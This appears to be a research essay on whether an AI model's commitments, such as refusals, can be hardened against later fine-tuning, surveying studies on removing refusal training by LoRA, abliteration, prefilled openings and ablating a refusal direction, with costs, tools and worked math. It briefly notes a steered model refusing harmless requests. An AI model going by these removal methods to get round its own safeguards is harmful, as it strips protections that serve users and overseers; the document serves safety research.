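# Can some of an AI model's commitments be made harder to change than others?

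## What it means for a commitment to be harder to change

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developer usually trains it to refuse some requests and hold certain values, such as honesty, and sometimes to lack certain knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. Each of these is a commitment, meaning a stable disposition of the model that someone may want to protect. Later training by the developer, a paying customer or a stranger who downloaded the model can undo a commitment, intentionally or not.

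Developers want most of a model's behaviour to stay easy to change, because customers ask for different tones and specialities and developers need to fix their own mistakes. But they may want a few commitments to resist change more than the rest, and those would form a protected tier.

### What a model consists of

A model consists mainly of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. They are arranged in rectangular grids called matrices. Running the model mostly involves turning each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of thousands of numbers and multiplying that list by one matrix after another. The intermediate results are called activations, and they differ with every prompt. Someone with enough access can tamper with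 either the weights or the activations.

The matrices are arranged in layers, often several dozen, that run in sequence. In the transformer, the design used by most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A neuron is one unit of the feed-forward part and computes a single number, which may be high for some kinds of input and close to zero for others.

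For each token, one running list of numbers passes through all the layers. This is the residual stream, an idea that course notes from Bau Lab, a university research group, credit to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A layer takes the list as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

new stream = old stream + layer(old stream)

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an early layer's contribution stays available to later layers unless something cancels it, and many layers can each contribute a little to the same behaviour. A refusal might therefore depend on one layer or on many, and only experiments can show which.

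### How training writes a commitment, and overwrites it

Pretraining comes first and takes the most computation. The developer runs the model on an enormous body of general text. At each step, the training program calculates which small change to each weight would have made the actual next token more likely. This set of changes is called the gradient, and the program moves all the weights slightly in that direction. Post-training is shorter and uses example conversations and ratings of answers to teach the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and keep a certain character. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, and anyone with the right access can do it.

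All of this training adjusts the same weights by much the same procedure. By default, nothing in the network marks which weights a refusal depends on, so a training step that improves the model's legal drafting may also change some of them. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) starts from the observation that a small amount of harmful data can rapidly change a model that was safe at release.

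Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory. A cheaper method, now very common, came from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. The name stands for low-rank adaptation. It leaves an original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, but it can change the layer's output along at most r independent directions. B starts as all zeros, so at the start of training the model behaves exactly as before.

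The saving is easy to work out. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count of trained numbers as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs, with 8 as its rank and 4096 as a typical size. For one matrix of 4096 by 4096:

- full fine-tuning trains 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers
- LoRA at rank 8 trains 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many

The saving was even larger on GPT-3, because Hu and colleagues adapted only two of the attention matrices in each layer, at rank 4. The stored file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. For some tasks, a rank of one or two was enough, even though the matrices' full rank was 12,288.

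Two features of LoRA matter for protecting a commitment. A user can merge BA into W without changing the model's shape or speed, and can subtract it later. The addition is also a small file that people can share, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing public supply of ready-made LoRA modules. If one person spends weeks breaking a commitment in a model that anyone can download, the next person may need only the file. Any figure for how hard a commitment is to break therefore measures the effort required of the first person to break it.

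### Which commitment, and who is trying to change it

Refusals are the narrowest kind of commitment and the easiest to test, because testers can send the model a set of requests and count how many it declines. A model that learned in post-training not to explain how to make a nerve agent may still have the relevant chemistry in its weights.

Changes in broader values are harder to detect. A disposition to be honest, or to avoid flattering people, affects a model's behavior in thousands of different situations, so a short list of prompts cannot establish that it has survived. The disposition can also weaken only in part. For example, the model may stay honest about facts but become less honest about its own mistakes.

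A model may also fail to help because it does not know how, after the developer kept material out of training or tried to remove it afterwards. To break this kind of limit, someone has to teach the model what it lacks. The effort required depends on how much the model must learn and whether they have the material to teach it. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) uses one definition of resistance for both teaching a new harmful task and removing existing safeguards. That seems right as a definition, though the two probably take very different amounts of effort.

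How hard a commitment is to change also depends on a person's access to the model. Someone who can only send prompts cannot alter the weights. A clever prompt may steer the activations so that the model complies, but the next conversation starts with the same weights.

With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads data, the developer runs the training on its own machines, and the customer can use the altered model without holding its weights. The developer can screen the data, cap the number of training steps, mix in its own safety examples, and test the result before serving it. The developer has none of these checks with open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. The holder chooses the data and training settings, can delete neurons or edit activations directly, and can try as often as the budget allows. The developer cannot recall the copy. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition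 Numbers* treats the service and open weights as separate settings, and generally assumes an attacker who controls the training settings and has a limited training budget.

A developer who reports that a commitment is "hard to change" tells the reader very little unless they also say which of these people would find it hard.

### Resistance and the resistance ratio

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* offers a formal starting point. Let M(t) be the model after t steps of harmful training, let f be a score for how harmful its behaviour is on a harmful dataset D, and let φ be the highest score that the defender will tolerate. A model has strong resistance if

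f(M(t), D) ≤ φ for every number of steps t

Making a commitment permanent looks impossible when a model's weights are open, since anyone with the weights and unlimited time could train a new model over the old one. The practical question is how many training steps it takes to change the commitment.

Resistance here means the least effort, measured in training steps, tokens of data or money, needed to break a commitment while leaving the model's general abilities largely intact. It describes how the weights respond to being altered, regardless of whether the model objects to retraining. Testers can try only some of the possible methods, and an untried one might take less effort, so a measured resistance is an upper limit on the true figure.

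A tier needs a comparison as well:

resistance ratio = resistance of the protected commitment ÷ resistance of an ordinary one

Both figures must use the same units and assume the same kind of access. The ratio is probably too high, because a tester soon finds something close to the easiest way to break an ordinary refusal but is more likely to miss the easiest way to break a protected one.

The numbers in this example are invented. A model has a commitment to refuse help with nerve agents, which its developer wants to make harder to change, and an ordinary default of declining to write insults. An attacker tries to remove both using the developer's fine-tuning service. A commitment counts as broken when the model complies with more than half of the test requests and still keeps at least 95% of its original score on general tests.

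| Invented case | Steps to break the nerve-agent refusal | Steps to break the insult refusal | Resistance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post-training | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Everything hardened | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Only the nerve-agent refusal hardened | 5,000 | 100 | 50 |

Hardening everything makes the attacker's work fifty times longer, which may be well worth doing, but it doesn't make some commitments harder to change than others. A novelist who wants a model that writes convincing insults also needs 5,000 steps, and so does the developer who wants to change a default that turned out to be a bad idea.

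*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines a condition called trainability: the model should learn a harmless dataset in about as many steps as it did before immunization. The paper makes this condition optional because a defence can stop attacks without it, but a protected tier requires it because the model's other commitments must stay trainable. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) includes the condition in its goal, which is to make fine-tuning difficult on a harmful task but not on others, while the model keeps its performance on its original task. That is close to the idea of a tier, but the paper analyses a linear network on which the attacker trains only a final classifier, which is much simpler than a language model.

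A report of the ratio should also give the two costs it compares. If an ordinary refusal costs $1 to remove, a ratio of 50 means that the more resistant refusal costs $50 to remove. The ratio can also fall sharply when access changes. Suppose someone obtains the weights of the third model in the table and finds a direct edit that removes either refusal for $20 of computing. The ratio is then 1 for anyone with the weights, though it is still 50 for customers of the fine-tuning service.

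Suppose, in another invented example, that after 300 steps of training on nerve-agent material the model produces only gibberish. The model has not kept its commitment in any useful sense, because it no longer does anything, though a developer who cares only about misuse might be content that it gives no help with nerve agents. Even then, an attacker with open weights can go back to the original file and try gentler training settings. If harmless training triggers the same collapse, the defence also harms ordinary customers. And if the commitment is a value such as honesty, a collapsed model is no substitute for the honest, working one the developer wanted. It is therefore sensible to record a collapse as a separate outcome and keep looking for a run that breaks the commitment but leaves the model's abilities intact, since resistance is measured by how much training that run takes.

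One commitment might take more training steps to change than another partly because of the shape of the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The loss on the attacker's data is like a landscape over all possible weights, and training is like a walk downhill. The walk is slow where the ground curves sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others, as in a long narrow valley. The condition number measures this unevenness as the largest curvature divided by the smallest, and one line of work tries to make it large for harmful tasks only. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* finds that this is not enough by itself, because the loss can still fall quickly if the ground is steep at the point where the developer released the model. The paper proposes putting that point on a plateau, so that harmful training starts on nearly flat ground. An attacker who controls the step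 size could presumably cross part of a plateau by taking larger steps, which is one reason to let the attacker choose the settings in any test.

### Ranked rules on paper

Developers already rank their models' rules in writing. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading developers around the world have begun to publish "model specs", documents that describe how their models should behave. For example, OpenAI's spec ranks its rules explicitly.

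OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules have the most authority, and no system, developer or user message can override them. They are mostly prohibitions, on things such as catastrophic risks and direct physical harm. System rules come next. Only OpenAI can set them, and they can vary with the product or the user's age. Below them are instructions from developers who build on the model, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure, so it imposes root rules only where it thinks the whole range of users needs them. It prefers to make as many instructions as possible guidelines.

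OpenAI replaced that edition on October 29, 2026 with one reorganised around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

This has the same structure as a protected tier, which suggests why a developer might want one. A company that lets customers retrain its model would like the rule on biological weapons to survive the retraining, but would not mind if the default tone changed.

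OpenAI's hierarchy determines which instruction should win when two conflict in a conversation, but not how many training steps it would take to remove each rule. A model could rank a root rule above a guideline in every conversation and still lose either one after the same hundred steps. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and explains that it deliberately leaves out the training recipe. Ordinary refusals take little effort to remove, so a rule's high rank in the Model Spec is no evidence that it would survive further training.

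Models also don't follow the text exactly, even before anyone tampers with them. OpenAI gives several reasons: training can lag behind a new edition, it can teach something the Spec forbids, it cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, with the October 2026 edition, the company again admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and said it was testing new training methods.

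### The risk of protecting a mistake

One objection to a protected tier is that it would protect errors too, and developers do change their minds about important rules. In the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the rule on controlling and communicating side effects (an agent asked to tidy a folder should not delete files nobody mentioned) was at root level. The 2026 edition moved it to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he relays an AI model's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. Had OpenAI hardened all its root rules in the weights in 2025, it would have had to undo that work for this rule a year later or live with a model that no longer matched the Spec. OpenAI lists revisability among the criteria by which it judges the Spec.

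The usual reply is that the tier should hold only a few narrow rules that nobody can picture wanting to reverse. The same revision gives this some support, because the side-effects rule moved while OpenAI's short list of red-line principles, which covers weapons of mass destruction and child abuse among other things, did not change. One revision is weak evidence, and some of those principles are broad, such as the one that humanity should control how AI is used. Still, a ban on helping to build biological weapons looks safer to harden than a rule about side effects.

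The reply works less well in borderline cases. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents may also refuse a doctor who asks how to treat exposure to one, and hardening the refusal could harden that error too. If the developer keeps a copy of the model from before the hardening, the mistake takes time and money to fix but isn't permanent. That doesn't fix copies of the hardened model that other people have already downloaded.

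It also leaves out the commitments that some people would most like to protect. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 Spec has a new section requiring the model to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. Anyone who worries about AI systems escaping control would consider this one of the most important commitments to protect, but it is far too broad to count as a narrow rule.

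## What it costs to remove ordinary refusal training

A protected tier of commitments has to be harder to change than an ordinary refusal, so the cost of removing an ordinary refusal is the baseline. Researchers have measured that cost on open-weight models since 2023, when it was already low, and it has fallen a lot since then.

### Removing refusals on purpose

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used LoRA on a single GPU to undo the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They spent less than $200 on renting the GPU and generating training examples. The model was the most capable open-weight model at its release, and Meta had invested heavily in its safety training. The original refused 744 of 783 harmful questions (95%), and the altered version refused 5 (0.6%). The altered version kept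 its general abilities. Its scores rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion.

For a protected tier, the breakdown by subject matters more than the total. The 783 questions covered seven categories of misuse, and the altered model refused at most two questions in any of them. It also answered most questions in an eighth category, copyright, which the training examples had left out. The comparison covers only the model before and after training, so some refusals may have lasted longer than others during it. But the same $200 removed nearly all of them, which suggests a resistance ratio close to 1 between any two categories.

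By July 2024 the price was much lower. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed refusals from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in five minutes, for under $0.50 of rented computing, and from the 70-billion version in 45 minutes, for under $2.50. Newer methods cut the times to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. He estimates that the same job took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023.

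The $200 and $2.50 figures are not quite comparable, because the first includes the cost of making the training examples, while Volkov reused examples from earlier projects. His success rate also counts any attempt to answer, so a model that produced gibberish could score well. But he reports that the answers looked reasonably good on informal inspection and that scores on standard exams barely dropped, so gibberish probably doesn't explain his success rate.

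The result is an adapter file of under 100 megabytes that anyone can attach to their own copy of Llama 3, so only the first person has to pay the $2.50.

At these prices, a resistance ratio of 50 raises the cost only to $125, which would stop almost nobody. Raising it to $1 million would take a ratio of 400,000. These figures cover only computing, not the skill and preparation an attacker needs, so the real baseline is somewhat higher, though probably not high enough for a ratio of 50 to be an effective deterrent.

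Lermen and colleagues knew of no technique that provably removes an unsafe ability without compromising the model. They suggested the more modest goal of guaranteeing that a model withstands LoRA fine-tuning up to a certain rank. A developer could state and test such a guarantee, but it would not cover an attacker who used a higher rank or a different method.

### Uncovering an ability and adding one

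OpenAI tried to remove the safeguards from its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while the model kept its score on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The researchers assumed an expert adversary with a budget in the millions of dollars, but that budget was for the whole study, most of which went well beyond refusals, so it is not an estimate of what removing them cost.

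In the rest of the study, the researchers tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. On one test of long answers about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused, while the altered model scored above the human expert baseline. On finding errors in laboratory protocols, where refusals had not been the obstacle, the altered model stayed below the experts even after training aimed at that skill. The released model never refused the hacking tests, and further training produced only a slight gain that was within the margin of error. Most of the failures on those tests came from general weaknesses such as mishandling tools and managing time badly.

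Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker access to the abilities it already has, but adding new abilities takes much more work. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. The altered model performed worse overall than o3, which OpenAI then offered only through its own services. That was somewhat reassuring in 2025, but we can infer little from it about the much more capable open models of 2026.

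Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the gap between what a model does with its safeguards and what it can do without them. They multiply two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = compliance with dangerous requests × accuracy on a test of related knowledge

The knowledge test is multiple choice, with questions harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The researchers also score whichever answer letter the model gives the highest probability, so a model inclined to refuse still gets a score for what it knows.

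Researchers tested Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, but complied with up to 95% after their safeguards were removed. Accuracy on the biology test rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. As an illustration, multiplying compliance by accuracy at the extremes of these ranges gives a rough measure of how often a model would provide correct dangerous information. Removing the safeguards would raise this figure from 0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 0.04 to 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.81 for the largest model, and from about 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest. Evaluations of the intact models would show almost no difference between the two, although the larger one answers far more biology test questions correctly.

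The product is a rough proxy, since a model that picks the right multiple-choice answer may still be unable to write instructions that work. Dombrowski and colleagues looked at only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to survive tampering.

Removing refusal training by fine-tuning typically lowered ratings of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. The drop was smaller for larger models. Some of the small fine-tuned models would not count as successful removals under a strict threshold for keeping general abilities intact. An attacker can avoid most of this damage by editing the weights directly, which requires no training. This method, which hobbyists call abliteration, left the quality of answers about the same.

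### Altered models in circulation

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU (2026), an American public radio station. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported a July count of more than 6,500, which also included models labelled "uncensored" and "heretic".

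Heretic is a free tool for removing refusals. In a test published by the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice in May 2026, as described by the law firm Akerman, Heretic took under ten minutes on a standard laptop to strip the safeguards from open models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and others. Its creator reports that people have used it to make over 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads between them.

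A model labeled "uncensored" on a download page may still refuse requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a study from October 2025, tested 20 altered models and found that they complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Altered models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as ones with 70 billion. The 20 most popular providers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads, so a small number of people remove the refusals for most users.

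Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, calls safety alignment "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing it just turns a model into an answering machine. Many people who download these models presumably only want to be rid of refusals they find silly, not to get help with a crime. But the usual methods remove all kinds of refusals together, so someone who wants ruder fiction also gets a model that will discuss biological weapons. A protected tier is meant to solve this problem.

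Removing refusal training has become more dangerous as models have become more capable. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) studied an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build working cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and reports that the same techniques failed against its own safeguarded models, so it would be good for a neutral party to repeat the comparison. Altered copies of the Z.ai model are already in circulation. The maker of one claims that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, according to Stokel-Walker, and Gizmodo reports that the startup Abliteration has launched a commercial version without many of the usual safeguards.

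Dollar figures for models this capable are scarce. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, but that number is secondhand and needs a firmer source before anyone relies on it. If it is roughly right, the increase from Volkov's $2.50 could come from the cost of running a much bigger model, so it would not show that refusals had become harder to remove.

### Losing refusals by accident

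Refusals can also weaken when nobody is trying to remove them. Early evidence came from Qi and colleagues' *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). As Lermen and colleagues recount, Qi's team used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and found that training on harmless data reduced safety, and that a tiny harmful dataset was enough to undo the safety training.

Training a model on a task such as legal drafting doesn't penalise changes that happen to weaken its refusals, and a company that tests only the drafting may not notice them.

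Dombrowski and colleagues still considered accidental loss a threat in 2025. Their toolkit tests it separately from deliberate removal, using conversations in which every answer is safe, and they point out that a well-meaning company might then publish the weakened model or offer it to the public. But their main result comes from deliberate removal, so the size of the accidental effect in recent models is less certain than the effect of an attack.

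When a developer keeps its weights private and sells fine-tuning, customers may well weaken refusals by accident more often than on purpose. Accidental weakening is probably also easier to prevent, because harmless training affects refusals only as a side effect. A hardened refusal might survive thousands of customers' projects and still be removed by one person who sets out to remove it. Anyone who claims to have a protected tier should therefore report separate figures for harmless and hostile training.

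### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give the most mathematical explanation of why refusal training is so easy to remove when it took so much work to put in. A model that has been through safety training tends to spring back towards its pretrained behaviour when someone trains it further, an effect they call elasticity.

The argument starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. For a whole text:

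code length = sum over all tokens of −log₂ p(token, given the tokens before it)

Apart from the units, this is the loss that training reduces. A model trained on several datasets is therefore a single compressor for all of them, with too little capacity to store every pattern perfectly. In Ji and colleagues' mathematical model, the compressor fits the average of the datasets, weighted by size, so patterns from a large dataset dominate.

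They then consider three datasets. D₁ is the pretraining text, D₂ is the much smaller set of safety examples, and D₃ is whatever someone trains on afterwards, which is smaller still. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, so that higher is worse. The main theorem describes what happens as D₃ grows:

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁| ÷ |D₂| and l = |D₃| ÷ |D₂|

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". Both fits get worse, but the fit to the safety examples gets worse about k times as fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer pretrains on 10 trillion tokens and uses 10 billion tokens of safety examples, so k is 1,000. If later training raises the model's loss on pretraining text by 0.001 bits per token, it raises the loss on the safety examples by roughly one bit per token, which roughly halves the probability of each token in a typical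 refusal. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the stiff spring a little and the soft one a lot. A larger dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring.

The proof assumes that probability is spread over the possible texts in a Pareto distribution, which the authors call the theory's main limitation. The theorem also treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together, which is arguably a bigger problem. Developers train on them in sequence, and the most recent dataset can affect a model out of proportion to its size. If size were all that mattered, it is hard to see how a comparatively small set of safety examples could make a model refuse so reliably.

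Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. First, they saved three versions of a model during ordinary fine-tuning, then compared the training loss when an early version learned to imitate a later one with the loss when a later version learned to imitate an earlier one. Going backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny. On the safety data, those for the two Llama 2 models ranged from 0.0007 to 0.0142, on losses of about 0.25. This is consistent evidence that going backwards is easier, but the differences are nowhere near the orders of magnitude that the theorem allows for.

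In the second experiment, the researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training started out safest, but their safety fell fastest and they ended up less safe than the others. After the initial drop, the decline levelled off. The same thing happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, so the effect isn't limited to safety training. It was stronger in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of one small model that had gone through more pretraining. These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the researchers did not follow the effect through a full cycle of pretraining and alignment.

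The theorem seems to suggest that a developer could create a protected tier by training some refusals on more data than others. Ji and colleagues let the larger dataset represent the main aims of alignment and the smaller one its secondary aims. On that reading, a refusal taught with fifty times as much data as another should weaken about fifty times more slowly, giving a resistance ratio of around 50. But in the second experiment, extra safety training made the fall steeper. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since the theorem compares two datasets within one model and the experiment compares different models. Still, a developer who relied only on adding examples of the protected refusal would be taking a risk.

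It is safer to infer from elasticity that a commitment should last better if it agrees with the pretraining data, because reverting toward that data wouldn't undo it. Ji and colleagues mention cleaning the pretraining data as an effective but expensive option.

### Refusals in the first few words

Another explanation, proposed by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, is that ordinary safety training changes a model's output mainly in the first few tokens. An answer that begins with "I cannot" is by far the most likely to continue as a refusal, but one that begins with "Sure, here is" will most likely go on to answer the request, and the safety training may have done little to change that.

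If so, an attacker only has to make a different opening more likely, which is a smaller change than retraining the model's whole response to requests about nerve agents. It would also help explain why models can lose their refusal training by accident. Harmless training examples usually begin by helping, so training on them makes helpful openings more likely in general.

A result from Lermen and colleagues fits this explanation fairly well, though they collected it for another purpose. When they ended each harmful prompt with "Sure, here is" and removed the model's standing instructions, Llama 2-Chat refused between 35% and 55% of the time, instead of almost every time. These changes prevented about half of the refusals without any training, which suggests that the first few words are a large part of the explanation but not all of it.

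This account offers the most hope to anyone building a protected tier. If it is right, a developer could make the few most important refusals harder to remove by training the model to return to refusing partway through a harmful answer, while leaving the rest shallow and easy to change. This training would leave the model's existing knowledge intact, however, so an attacker who trained it on long harmful answers, rather than just their openings, might still remove those refusals.

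### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain et al., 2023) examined how fine-tuning affects abilities a model already has. It mostly used small models and artificial tasks, which made the inner workings easier to inspect. Fine-tuning rarely removed an ability, even when the model stopped showing it. Usually the model had learned a small change, which the paper calls a wrapper, on top of the old ability, and a little more training brought that ability back.

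Commercial chatbots are very different from those small models, but the later evidence supports the same conclusion. In tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, the models' knowledge of dangerous biology was about the same before and after the safeguards were removed. Safety training had changed whether the models would use that knowledge without removing it.

On this view, every refusal leaves the model's underlying ability intact, and protecting the refusal at best makes that ability harder to reach. The attacker never has to teach the model anything. A limit on what the model knows should be harder to remove, because the attacker would have to teach it what is missing. Wallace and colleagues provide some support for this, since they had OpenAI's own training methods and still improved gpt-oss's hacking ability only a little.

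That makes a knowledge limit look like the better candidate for a protected tier, but only where the harm depends on knowledge that the developer can leave out. A developer who wants a model to stay honest can't do the same, because the model needs to know how people lie to write convincing fiction or recognise a scam. And if a developer tries to remove knowledge by fine-tuning a finished model, much of it will remain in the model, according to the wrapper view.

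## Looking for refusal in the model's activations

A developer can harden a model's refusal to help with nerve agents without also hardening its refusal to write insults only if the two refusals depend on at least partly different mechanisms in the network. If both depend on the same mechanism, anything that breaks one will tend to break the other. Some researchers have looked for that mechanism in the weights. Others have looked in the activations, and their work led to the idea of a refusal direction.

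### How to find a direction and test it

An activation is a list of numbers, so it corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per number. In Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model that several of these studies use, the space has 3,584 dimensions. Refusal corresponds to a direction in this space if the model's activations consistently shift that way whenever it is about to refuse.

The standard way to look for one is difference-in-means. A researcher runs the model on some harmful prompts and some harmless ones, records the activation at the same layer and the same point in each prompt, and subtracts one average from the other:

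r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

This invented example has only two numbers per activation:

| Invented prompt | Activation | Amount along r |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Harmful 2 | (6, 7) | 9.2 |
| Harmless 1 | (1, 3) | 3.0 |
| Harmless 2 | (3, 1) | 2.6 |

The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1 that points the same way. The last column is the dot product of each activation with r̂. For the first prompt, that is 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.4.

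So far this is only a correlation. Harmful prompts might also be ruder than harmless ones, and r would then reflect the rudeness even if rudeness had nothing to do with refusing. To find out whether r affects refusal, the researcher has to change the activations and see what the model does.

One test takes the direction out of an activation x:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

The first harmful prompt becomes (4, 5) − 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12), so the amount along r is now 0. If the model now answers harmful prompts, the direction was necessary for refusing them. The other test adds r to a harmless prompt, so (1, 3) becomes (4, 7). The amount along r rises from 3.0 to 8.0, well into the harmful range. If the model then refuses to give a cake recipe, the direction is sufficient to cause a refusal.

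A direction can pass both tests without being the only one that would, and neither test shows what the direction represents.

### One direction in 13 models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then kept the one that worked best on a small separate set.

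The unaltered models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench, a standard test set. With the direction removed, they mostly stopped refusing and wrote unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In a small replication, *Refusal Is Redundantly Distributed, Not Localized*, adding the direction raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 15% to 99%.

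On a second test set, HarmBench, Arditi and colleagues measured how often six of the models complied with 159 harmful requests:

| Model | Unaltered | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
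| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. Llama 2's default system prompt includes explicit safety guidelines, and the Llama models kept most of their refusals when it was used. The researchers doubt that its wording fully explains the difference. Anyone who has the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the last column is the relevant one for open models.

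The models' general abilities hardly changed. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU and from 91.2 to 90.8 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But scores dropped consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Llama 3 70B fell from 61.8 to 59.5. The test's questions cover topics such as conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models tend to refuse.

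Someone with the weights can make the change permanent for under $5 of computing, even in a 70-billion-parameter model. Removing refusals by fine-tuning cost about the same in 2024, so the discovery did not make the attack much cheaper. But it suggested a reason that refusals of such different requests disappear together.

### Many directions, but few backups

Arditi and colleagues presented their result as proof that such a direction exists, and thought there were probably better ways to find one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used training instead of averaging. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until it passed both tests and could be removed without changing answers to harmless prompts. Removing the resulting directions had fewer side effects, and lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less on average than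 removing directions found by averaging.

They then looked for whole regions of directions that work. Take a few basis directions b₁ to bₙ, all at right angles to each other, and combine them in any amounts that aren't negative:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

The result is a cone, and every direction inside it should control refusal. The researchers tested 256 directions sampled from each cone. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tried, although the weakest directions controlled refusal less well as the number of dimensions grew. Larger models seemed to support cones with more dimensions.

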